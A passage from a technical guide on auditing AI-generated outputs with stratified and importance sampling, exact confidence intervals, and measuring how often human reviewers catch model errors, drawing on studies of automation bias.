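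A better confidence score makes the estimate more precise. If each band's share of the checks equals its share of the outputs, the variance of a single check falls from 0.0502 under simple random sampling to 0.0427 in the running example. The difference of 0.0075, a 15% reduction, is the resolution term of the Brier score from the previous section. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of an image classifier on many datasets. Stratifying by predicted correctness cut the mean squared error about tenfold on some datasets and not at all on others.

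### Dividing the checks among the bands

Proportional allocation gives each band the same share of the checks as it has of the outputs. Equal allocation gives every band the same number. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, samples a band in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

n_h = n × W_h S_h / Σ W_k S_k

One more check in band h reduces the variance by about W_h² S_h²/n_h². If this reduction is larger in one band than in another, moving a check from the second band to the first improves the estimate. The reductions are equal when n_h is proportional to W_h S_h.

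In the running example, the standard deviations are 0.099, 0.271 and 0.458, so the products W_h S_h are 0.070, 0.054 and 0.046. With 1,000 checks, the designs compare as follows (standard errors in percentage points).

| Design | High | Middle | Low | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, high-band rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 700 | about 200 | about 100 | 0.708 | 0.376 |
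| Proportional | 700 | 200 | 100 | 0.653 | 0.376 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Neyman | 410 | 320 | 270 | 0.537 | 0.491 |

Neyman allocation is best for estimating the overall error rate but gives an imprecise estimate for the high band. Its 410 checks there should find about four errors, and exactly four would give a 95% confidence interval for the high-confidence error rate of 0.27% to 2.5%, or about 190 to 1,740 wrong outputs a month. An organisation that accepts these outputs without review could hardly set a threshold from a range that wide.

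It is better to decide first how precisely the audit must measure the high band, then divide the remaining checks. In this workflow, reviewers already look at the other two bands. If their verdicts were fully reliable, all 1,000 audit checks could go to the high band, which would reduce the standard error to 0.31 points for that band and 0.22 points for the overall rate. Reviewers make mistakes, so some checks should still go to the queue, but fewer than the 59% that Neyman allocation assigns to it.

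Equal allocation does nearly as well as Neyman allocation here but can do very badly in other settings. Choi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answer 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, and state a probability that each answer was correct. They divided the answers into five equal-width confidence bands and merged neighbouring bands until each held at least 25 answers. They then simulated 5,000 audits for each combination of budget and allocation, revealing the correct answers only for the sampled questions, and compared the estimates with the model's true accuracy of 80.54%.

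All the allocations gave estimates with almost no bias. With 200 labels, the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical distance from the truth, was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations. Equal allocation was less accurate than simple random sampling without confidence bands, which would have had an error of about 2.8 points according to the formula for that method.

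The reason is that GPT-5.5's confidence was very unevenly distributed across the bands. If 90% of outputs fall in one of four bands, equal allocation gives that band 50 of 200 labels instead of its proportional share of 180, which nearly doubles its contribution to the standard error. The sparse bands get far more labels than their small weight in the total justifies. In the running example, the high band is also the largest, but its outputs are nearly all correct, so its standard deviation is small. The smaller bands have larger standard deviations, so the product W_h S_h is similar across the three bands and equal allocation is close to optimal. This balance depends on the example's numbers, so equal allocation isn't a safe default.

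The experiment tests the sampling formulas rather than a real audit. Its reference answers had no errors, and every question had one correct option.

### When the standard deviations are unknown

Neyman allocation needs the standard deviation in each band, which depends on the error rate that the audit is meant to find. A bad guess can make the estimate less precise than one from a simple random sample. Suppose the auditors trust a score that puts the high band at 99.9% correct, and guess the other bands' error rates correctly. Neyman's formula then gives the high band only 181 of the 1,000 checks. If that band's true error rate is 3%, the standard error of the overall rate is 0.95 percentage points, compared with 0.79 for a simple random sample.

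Fogliato and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated the standard deviations from the models' own scores. On one image dataset, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to the outputs with the highest predicted accuracy, whose correctness varied more than the scores implied. On some datasets it did worse than simple random sampling. Overconfident scores make this mistake likely, and the accepted stream then gets the fewest checks when it has more errors than expected.

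A pilot sample can replace the guess. Choi and colleagues check ten random outputs from each band and estimate each error rate as (errors + ½)/(checks + 1). They then divide the remaining checks among the bands according to each band's number of unchecked outputs and estimated standard deviation. The added half matters when errors are rare. In the running example, ten checks of the high band find no errors 90% of the time. Without the half, the band's estimated standard deviation in those cases would be zero, and the band would get no further checks, despite its 700 errors.

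With the half, the band's estimated error rate is 4.5%, which is too high. If the pilot also finds one error in the middle band and three in the low band, the high band gets 56% of the remaining checks instead of the ideal 41%. The standard error of the overall rate is then about 0.57 points, still lower than under proportional allocation. Because the pilot results influence the later sample sizes, simply pooling all the checks can bias the estimate. To avoid this, Choi and colleagues let each pilot output count only for itself and use the second sample to represent everything the pilot left out.

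A small pilot can still misjudge which errors cause most of the bias. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes audits of records that an AI system labelled for use in a statistical analysis. In a pilot of 350 records about LinkedIn profiles, the auditors found 62 cases that the system had missed and 8 that it had flagged wrongly. The misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the resulting bias, so the second wave of checks went to unflagged records. In a synthetic test where misses caused only 12% of the bias, however, the estimate from 400 checks was 45%, with a 90% interval from 12% to 80%. The second wave was therefore split between flagged and unflagged records. It took 1,500 checks before the second wave went to the flagged records, where most of the bias came from.

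Neyman allocation may not be worth the extra effort if the bands have similar standard deviations. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, tested stratified human checks on two collections of student essays that ChatGPT had scored. Stratification cut the variance by about 20% compared with simple random sampling. Neyman allocation reduced it by only a few percent more, even with the true standard deviations, which a real auditor would not have. Mozer and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default, and suggest a pilot of 5–10% of the units for anyone who wants to try Neyman allocation.

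That advice suits essay scores, but error rates from 1% to 30% make the standard deviations much more unequal. In the running example, Neyman allocation gives 32% less variance than proportional allocation. An organisation that has audited the same bands before can use those results and often won't need a pilot. For a first audit, proportional allocation is reasonable, with extra checks in any band whose own error rate has to be known.

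### How many checks rare errors need

If a band's error rate is p, the chance that n random checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence after finding no errors, auditors need this chance to be at most 5% when p is 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 checks. The required number grows roughly in inverse proportion to the limit.

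| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, with no error found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Each error in the sample increases the number of checks needed to show that the band's error rate is below 1%. The sample needs 473 checks in total if it contains one error and 628 if it contains two. Auditors have to decide before they start how many errors they will allow, because extending the sample after each error gives the band repeated chances to pass.

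The table gives the smallest sample that could succeed, but a sample that small is often unlikely to succeed. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, 299 checks have only a 22% chance of finding no errors. Even at 0.1%, the chance is only about three quarters. To have roughly an 80% chance of showing that a true rate of 0.5% is below 1%, auditors need about 1,950 checks, with up to 12 errors allowed. The high band in the running example has an error rate of exactly 1%, so no sample size would properly establish that it is below 1%.

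Measuring a low error rate takes more checks than ruling out a high one. A standard error of one-fifth of the error rate requires about 2,475 checks at 1% and nearly 25,000 at 0.1%. According to *The Verification Tax* (2026), the number of labels needed to measure calibration error grows at least with the inverse square of the error rate if the tolerated calibration error shrinks along with that rate. A tenfold drop in errors then requires about a hundred times as many labels, compared with ten times as many for measuring the error rate itself. Estimating the accepted stream's error rate directly therefore takes fewer labels than verifying that the scores are calibrated.

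### Exact intervals and intervals that miss

The usual 95% interval for a share, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when errors are rare. If auditors find no errors, the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Gurram's annotators found 2 errors in 149 accepted fields, which gives an interval from −0.5% to 3.2%.

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids this. After x errors in n checks, its upper limit is the error rate at which x or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which x or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 2 errors in 149 checks, this gives 0.2% to 4.8%, the interval Gurram reported. The table gives other cases with an observed rate of 1%.

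| Errors found | Checks | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.21% to 2.9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.48% to 1.8% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 0.68% to 1.4% |

These limits hold for a single audit whose size is set in advance. Auditors who check the results every week and stop when they are satisfied need other methods, which a later section on detecting change covers.

Audits in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, are a well-documented example of intervals that miss their stated confidence. When Medicare's contractors suspect a provider of improper billing, they sample the payments it received, have a medical reviewer examine each one, and calculate a 90% lower confidence bound for the total overpayment. They usually demand that amount back. The bound should be below the true total in at least 90% of samples, or too many providers will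 have to repay more than they owe.

Edwards, Liu and Delage (2023), in *Model-based stratification of payment populations in Medicare integrity investigations*, tested the standard formula by simulation. They took real sets of payments, marked a random share of each set as wholly unjustified, drew samples, and counted how often the bound stayed below the true total. For one set of 249 power-wheelchair claims, many of them close to $4,000, the bound from a simple random sample of 30 stayed below the true total less than 90% of the time whenever more than about 60% of the claims were unjustified.

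The cause is skew. When nearly all such claims are unjustified, the overpayments consist of many amounts near $4,000 and a few zeros. A sample that happens to contain too few zeros overstates the average and understates the spread, so the formula subtracts too small a margin from an estimate that is already too high.

Stratification often made this worse. Edwards and colleagues selected 104 sets of payments for which a simple random sample of 30 had achieved at least about 89% confidence at all seven error rates they tried. They then stratified the payments by amount, using nine methods. With 30 payments in two strata, the widely used Dalenius–Hodges method reached that level for 22 of the 104 sets. With four strata, it did so for only one. Only one of the nine methods reached that level for more than about half of the sets, and it was usually less precise than a simple random sample. Splitting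 payments by size creates groups of similar amounts, like the wheelchair claims.

These failure rates don't carry over directly to AI outputs, because reviewers found more than 76% of the payments in the Medicare samples to be wholly or partly in error, and the auditors were estimating amounts of money. But the same mechanism applies when errors are rare. A sample with too few errors gives too low an estimate and too small a standard error, so its upper limit is too low. In the running example, suppose auditors check 299 outputs from the high band and calculate a 95% upper limit as the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. If they find no errors or just one, the limit falls below the true rate of 1%. This happens in 20% of samples, when it should happen in only 5%.

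For a single band, the exact interval solves the problem. For the overall rate, a simple, cautious upper limit is the sum of the three bands' exact upper limits, each calculated at 98.3% confidence and weighted by W_h. The chance that any of the three limits is too low is then at most 5%. Edwards and colleagues similarly point to conservative methods based on the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Their simulation is also worth copying. Before an audit, an organisation can invent sets of outputs with plausible error rates, apply its sampling plan to them thousands of times, and count how often the interval contains the true rate.

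### Small bands and clustered errors

The finite-population correction matters when auditors check a large part of a band. Suppose one document type contributes only 500 outputs a month to the high band, and auditors check 250 of them. The correction reduces the standard error by 29%. If they find no errors, the binomial calculation gives a 95% upper limit of 1.2%, while the hypergeometric one rules out five or more errors in the 500, for an upper limit of 0.8%. The 0.8% limit applies only to those 500 outputs. To judge how the system will do next month, auditors should leave the correction out, because next month's outputs were not in the population they sampled.

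Errors often cluster by template or source. One supplier's new invoice layout may cause the same mistake in every invoice. If auditors draw individual fields at random from the whole band, this doesn't invalidate the calculation for that month, since each draw still has the same chance of finding an error. But it is cheaper to open a document once and check all its fields, and then the fields in the sample are no longer independent. The usual correction is the design effect:

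design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of fields checked per document, and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster within documents, from 0 if they don't cluster to 1 if the fields in a document are always all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten fields per document and ρ = 0.11, the design effect is about 2, roughly what Gurram found for receipts and forms. Thirty documents with 299 fields and no errors are then equivalent to about 150 independent checks, so the upper limit is 2% rather than 1%. ρ can't be estimated from a sample without errors, so its value has to come from earlier audits or other bands.

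Clustering also makes forecasts less certain. An audit in March measures the error rate for that month's mix of suppliers. If one supplier with a troublesome layout doubles its volume in April, the error rate can rise well above March's upper limit even though the model hasn't changed.

A sample large enough to estimate an error rate may still miss a small cluster of errors. If a faulty template affects 20 of the 70,000 accepted outputs, 1,000 random checks have only a 25% chance of including any of them. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for checks of AI-generated summaries and other texts made up of many claims. Partial checks were least informative when a text was largely correct but contained a few hidden errors, and those errors became easier to miss as the text grew longer. The experiments used randomly chosen checks that were always correct, so they may understate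 the difficulty. Auditors have to look for faulty templates specifically, for instance by checking a few outputs from every new layout.

### Sampling more where errors are likely

Importance sampling allows auditors to concentrate on suspicious outputs and still estimate a rate. Each output gets its own probability of being drawn, and every error found counts in inverse proportion to that probability. In stratified importance sampling, auditors do this within each band. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, estimate the error rate in band h as

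ê_h = (1/n_h) × Σ z_i × p_i/q_i

where z_i is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is correct, p_i = 1/N_h is the probability of drawing it under equal chances, and q_i is the probability the auditors actually used. They then combine the bands with the weights W_h as before.

In the high band from the previous section, the 10,000 outputs with the lowest scores have a 4% error rate, and the other 60,000 have a 0.5% rate. If auditors make each of the 10,000 four times as likely to be drawn as each of the others, about 40% of the draws come from the low-scoring group. To correct for this, they count each error in that group as 0.36 errors and each error elsewhere as 1.43. In 1,000 draws, they can expect to find 19 errors, compared with 10 if every output were equally likely to be drawn, and the standard error falls from 0.31 to 0.28 percentage points. Without the weights, they would report an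 error rate of 1.9%, nearly twice the true rate.

Oversampling suspicious outputs more heavily finds more errors but makes the estimate less precise. If each suspicious output is 50 times as likely to be drawn, 1,000 draws find about 36 errors. But each error drawn from the other 60,000 outputs now counts as eight, and whether the sample contains none, one or two of them is largely luck. The standard error rises to 0.59 points, almost twice what it would be if every output were equally likely to be drawn. Confidently wrong outputs make this problem worse, because a score that fails to flag them also makes them unlikely to be drawn.

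Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, tested the method on six datasets, including a proprietary set of 342,035 outputs with an error rate of only 0.44%. On that set, with 500 labels, the mean squared error under simple random sampling was 6.3 times that of stratified importance sampling, 4.2 times that of importance sampling alone, and 2.6 times that of stratification alone. With 2,500 labels, importance sampling alone did about as well as the combination. On a set of handwritten digits with 80 labels, importance sampling alone did better, cutting the mean squared error of random sampling by a factor of 3.4, compared with 2.2 for the combination. On a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination did better than random sampling by a factor of 1.65. These results are selected from a larger set of tests, so an organisation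 trying the method for the first time should expect smaller gains.

A simpler design often does as well. Auditors can split the high band at the same score, treat the two parts as separate bands, and use Neyman allocation. In the example, this also gives a standard error of 0.28 points. Every output within a part has the same chance of being drawn, so auditors can still compute exact intervals for each part, which they can't do with unequal weights. Fogliato and colleagues left unequal probabilities out of their comparison because they add little once there are many strata.

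Unlike the other two designs, a targeted search can't estimate the error rate for all accepted outputs. Suppose an auditor picks 200 accepted invoices from a supplier with a history of trouble and finds errors in 60. Correcting them is useful, but the 30% error rate applies only to those 200 invoices. It can't be projected onto the other 69,800 accepted outputs, because nobody knows what chance each had of being picked, and for most it was probably zero. Weighting the results afterward can't fix this, because no weight can be calculated for an output that had no chance of selection.

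The search results can still contribute to an estimate if the auditors treat the 200 invoices as a separate, fully checked group and draw a random sample from the other 69,800 outputs. The estimated number of errors in the high band is then 60 plus 69,800 times the error rate in the random sample. The auditors need to log whether each output came from the search or the random draw, along with the selection probability of each randomly drawn output.

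## What approvals and corrections show when reviewers make mistakes

The calculations for the review queue have so far assumed that reviewers are always right. In practice, they pass some wrong outputs (false approvals) and change some correct ones (false corrections). Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, s the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct outputs that they change. The correction rate is then

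c = s × e + f × (1 − e)

where s × e is detected errors and f × (1 − e) is false corrections. The approval rate is 1 − c.

In the middle band of the running example, 1,600 of the 20,000 outputs are wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct outputs. They then correct 7.3% of the band (1,280 wrong outputs and 184 right ones) and approve the other 92.7%, including 320 errors. If the reviewers are rushed and catch only 40% of errors, they correct 4.1% and approve 95.9%. The approval rate rises by about three points, and the number of missed errors triples to 960.

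A better model could produce the same approval rate. If reviewers still caught 80% of errors and the model's error rate fell from 8% to 3.9%, they would also approve 95.9% of outputs, but only about 158 errors would get through. A rising approval rate can therefore mean a better model or a weaker check, and someone has to recheck approved outputs to find out which. Reviewers approve about 19,200 outputs in both cases, but 5.0% of those are wrong if the check has weakened and 0.8% if the model has improved. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 errors in the first case and two or three in the second.

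| Band | Outputs that are wrong | Correction rate if reviewers catch 80% | Correction rate if they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Middle | 8% | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| Low | 30% | 24.7% | 12.7% |

In the high-confidence band, reviewers' mistakes make the recorded error rate higher than the true rate. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct outputs will record an error rate of about 1.8% when the true rate is 1%. If they checked all 70,000 outputs, they would find 560 of the 700 errors and wrongly change 693 correct outputs, so more than half of the errors they recorded would not be errors. With these reviewers, the recorded rate is too high when the true rate is below about 4.8%, and too low when it is above that.

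Missed errors also raise the error rate of the whole workflow. If reviewers catch 80% of the 4,600 errors in the queue, 920 get through, which is more than the 700 in the accepted stream. After review, 1.6% of all outputs are then wrong, compared with 0.7% if reviewers caught every error in the queue. The rate is somewhat higher if the 254 false corrections replace right values with wrong ones.

### Correcting the error rate for reviewers' mistakes

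Rearranging the formula gives c = f + (s − f) × e, so

e = (c − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the high band, it gives (1.79% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 1%, which is the true rate.

The adjusted error estimate becomes unstable when errors are about as rare as false corrections. Suppose auditors wrongly change 1% of correct outputs. If they assume that this rate is 0.5%, they estimate an error rate of 1.6%. If they assume 1.5%, they estimate 0.4%, and if they assume 2%, the estimate is negative. A mistake about the catch rate matters less here. Assuming 60% or 90% instead of 80% gives an estimate of 1.3% or 0.9%. In the middle band, assuming a false-correction rate of 2% instead of 1% only lowers the estimate from 8% to 6.8%.

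The correction also becomes unreliable as s approaches f, because the denominator approaches zero when reviewers change wrong outputs hardly more often than correct ones. Even with good reviewers, it magnifies sampling error. For an error rate of 1%, with 1,000 checks in the high band and exact values for s and f, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for perfect reviewers. It rises to about 0.66 points if the auditors estimate f from 1,000 outputs known to be correct.

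For the high band, it is safer to have a more careful person recheck every error the auditors record. Out of 1,000 audited outputs, that means about 18 rechecks, which would confirm eight errors and reject ten. This removes nearly all the false corrections, so the auditors only have to allow for missed errors. Dividing the confirmed error rate of 0.8% by the catch rate of 80% gives an estimated error rate of 1%.

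Correcting an estimate for false positives but not for missed cases can make it worse. Veskoukis and Kalles (2025), in *Governance by Evidence*, used an AI system to count how often published models rely on data that privacy laws regulate. A human audit estimated what share of the system's positive results was right at each of five stages. Multiplying the count by these shares reduced it from 2,329 to 967. As they acknowledge, this removes false positives but doesn't add cases that the system missed. At one stage, according to the weighted audit, the system accepted about 494 articles, of which 376 were valid, and missed another 140. The true number was therefore about 515, much closer to the uncorrected 494 than to the corrected 376.

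### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer's catch rate depends on what the error looks like, what is on the screen and how much time the reviewer has. Automation bias is a common problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag. A reviewer who approves a wrong amount makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a missing invoice line makes an error of omission.

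*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The workers believed that an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them, copying errors that language models had made in earlier work. Each worker saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that broke a rule in the instructions. One correct figure looked wrong to people who had not understood the rules, and 21% of workers judged it correct.

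Reviewers catch misread digits more often than misapplied rules, so a single catch rate for all outputs is a simplification. If a new model misreads fewer digits but misapplies more rules, the same reviewers will catch a smaller share of its errors, and the approval rate will rise even if the total number of errors stays the same.

The review form can also change the correction rate. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but made fewer false corrections, so their accuracy was about the same (68%, against 66% for the others). A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect. Workers with favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones. Everyone in the experiment saw a suggested figure, so the results can't show how many errors people would have missed without one.

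Displayed answers had a much larger effect in an experiment with radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

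This is an example of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Correct suggestions also help people, so part of the gap may come from that help rather than from harm by wrong suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy below the baseline. Beck and colleagues found that three correct figures at the start made workers no more trusting than three wrong ones, so early success doesn't always build the trust that Dratsch's design relied on.

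Similar problems appear when people check language models' work. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the benefit. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always, which is roughly what a reviewer knows about queued outputs. In one study, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them even when those answers were wrong. In another, with 192 participants, reading arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

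Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed the code was faulty when a defect made a test fail. When the code passed the available tests, they often missed the defect while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't reveal it, and others misread evidence of it. Reviewers' catch rate therefore has to be measured, not inferred from their confidence.

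Evidence from medical notes is mixed. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a catch rate of about 88% if review introduced no new errors. *One note in three* (2026), which examines notes written by AI scribes, cites a much less encouraging comparison in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The comparison comes from a vendor's preprint, and some of the automated reviewer's findings may be false alarms, so the clinicians' catch rate could be higher than these figures suggest.

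### Rare errors and short reviews

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the proportion.

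Taking a majority vote of seven students made the miss rate higher still. If three independent reviewers each catch a share s of errors, the chance that at least two catch a given error is

s³ + 3s²(1 − s)

A majority of three reviewers catches 90% of errors when each reviewer catches 80%, but only 35% when each catches 40%. In the second case, sending an output for a further check whenever any one of the three objects would raise the share of errors caught to 78%, but would also produce roughly three times as many false alarms as one reviewer.

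Only 1% of outputs in the high band are wrong, compared with 15.3% in the queue, so auditors may catch a smaller share of errors in the high band than they do in the queue. The size of the effect is uncertain because the cell images are very different from invoices, but it is risky to correct the audit of the high band using a catch rate measured in the queue.

Short reviews are another likely cause of missed errors. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where a creditor can win by default if the debtor doesn't respond. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking more than a dozen requirements in each case, and a file averages about 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court approved 100% on the requirements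 that the researchers audited, but they found six (6.5%) that it should have rejected. The law students who checked the files for the researchers took 14.1 minutes per case and had written guidelines, so time may not be the only reason for the difference.

The effect of effort is easier to isolate with an AI reviewer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked drafts of company financial figures, some with a single wrong number inserted. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup in the source documents and all of them with nine. The task had exact answers that were easy to look up, so human reviewers shouldn't expect to catch everything just by taking longer.

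### A case where assistance improved review

Worledge and colleagues also tested whether an AI assistant would help people review these court cases. They randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. The assistant judged whether a case met each legal requirement and cited passages in the filings, which students could open and check.

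With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0%, and review time fell by 25.9%. Errors about the balance of the debt fell by 62%. Much of the improvement came from fewer false corrections. Students working alone wrongly objected to 31% of cases without minor defects, compared with 18% for students using the assistant. The share of minor defects that students caught rose only from 86% to 89%. The increase was larger for mistakes in the amount requested, from 61% to 94%, but there were only 18 such cases.

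These results are compatible with strong automation bias. Dratsch's experiment measured the effect of wrong suggestions, while the court study's main result averages over right and wrong ones, and the assistant alone was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. Assisted students accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that unassisted students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the citations may have helped them do so. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to verify, but can otherwise increase it.

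This suggests that an organisation with a review queue should show reviewers the relevant part of the source next to each value. It still has to measure separately how often reviewers catch the model's errors, because better average accuracy doesn't guarantee a high catch rate.

### Measuring the reviewers

Lonkar recommends reporting how often reviewers accept sampled machine errors and how often they change correct outputs. Measuring either rate requires a more reliable judgment of the output than the reviewer's own.

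In a blind re-review, another person works from the source document without seeing the model's answer, its score or the first reviewer's decision. This avoids anchoring, but reading a value from scratch usually takes longer than checking one. The results are also imprecise because the sample contains few errors. A random 500 outputs from the middle band would include about 40 wrong ones. If the first reviewers had caught 32 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from 64% to 91%. The sample should include corrected outputs as well as approved ones. At the 80% catch rate, 1.7% of the approved outputs in the middle band are wrong, and 12.6% of the corrections are false.

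Planted errors produce more data for less work. Auditors take outputs they know to be correct, add an error to each, and mix them into the queue. About 250 are enough to measure an 80% catch rate to within five percentage points. The auditors must list every planted error and remove it before the outputs go into use.

The catch rate then depends on which errors they plant. Workers in Beck's experiment caught 82% of swapped digits but only 31% of broken rules, so a test made up entirely of swapped digits would overstate their catch rate if most of the model's real errors were broken rules. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. A test that only alters existing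 values would not reveal this weakness. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

Litvak's test did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to everything could have scored 100. To address this, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers 45 copies of papers with planted errors and 15 clean copies in each of two research fields. A test of human reviewers likewise needs outputs that someone has carefully confirmed as correct.

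Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted items, for instance because the same document keeps coming back or the wrong value is implausible. Suppose they catch 60% of real errors but recognise half of the planted ones and catch all of those. Their measured catch rate would be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. Auditors can make planted items harder to recognise by copying real errors from earlier audits, using each one once, and keeping the form and file names the same as for ordinary items.

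Planting errors can also change how reviewers work. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. They kept the share of cancerous cells among the ordinary images at 20% and varied it among the test images, on which people received feedback. People missed cancerous cells less often when half of the test images showed them than when 20% did. Regularly planting errors and giving reviewers feedback on them might therefore help reviewers catch more errors. But if the organisation plants errors only during occasional tests, the catch rate may fall again afterward.

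Duplicate review means having two people check the same outputs independently, which doubles the cost. The simplest result is the share of outputs on which they agree, but this is high whenever errors are rare. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer corrected outputs at their usual rate but at random. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct outputs agree on 95.6% of outputs in the middle band, with a kappa of 0.68. In the high band, they agree on 97.7%, but kappa is only 0.35. Their skill is the same in both bands, so an organisation shouldn't set a single minimum kappa for all of them. Worledge and colleagues' annotators agreed on 92% of cases about the balance of the debt, with a kappa of 0.50.

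Comparing two reviews also gives an estimate of the total number of errors, including those both reviewers missed. In the middle band, each reviewer catches 1,280 errors and, if their misses are independent, 1,024 of these are caught by both. Multiplying the two reviewers' totals and dividing by the overlap gives 1,280 × 1,280 / 1,024 = 1,600, the true number. Misses are rarely independent, however, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If both reviewers catch all of the 800 easiest errors and each independently catches 60% of the other 800, they still catch 1,280 each, but the overlap rises to 1,088 and the estimate falls to 1,506. Seeing the same wrong answer from the model may also mislead both reviewers, and their high agreement then makes the reviews look more accurate than they are.

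Adjudication settles disagreements, usually by having a more experienced person examine the source and both verdicts. Lonkar distinguishes four causes of disagreement: a reviewer's mistake, an ambiguous document, unclear instructions, and a contradiction in the source itself. Only a reviewer's mistake belongs in that person's error rate. Unclear instructions need rewriting, and an illegible value should stay labeled illegible instead of getting an invented answer. Lonkar also advises keeping the original verdicts, because nobody can calculate agreement later without them.

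Adjudicators who see only disagreements will miss errors on which both reviewers agree, so it makes sense to send them a random sample of agreed outputs as well. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a panel of three models judged whether reviewers had found each planted error. The panel was unanimous 93.5% of the time, but the procedure still escalated 34.9% of the planted errors to a further check with the full paper, mostly because of uncertainty rather than disagreement.

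Adjudicators are also susceptible to anchoring. In *One note in three*, two raters judged possible clinical-note errors that an automated panel had confirmed, along with 13 findings it had rejected, included as foils. The raters endorsed all 13 foils and rejected only one item out of 46. They may have been right about some of the foils, but the paper doesn't rule out that they went along with whatever was flagged. Mixing in foils is an easy way to detect this habit.

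### Mistaken answer keys and apparent confident errors

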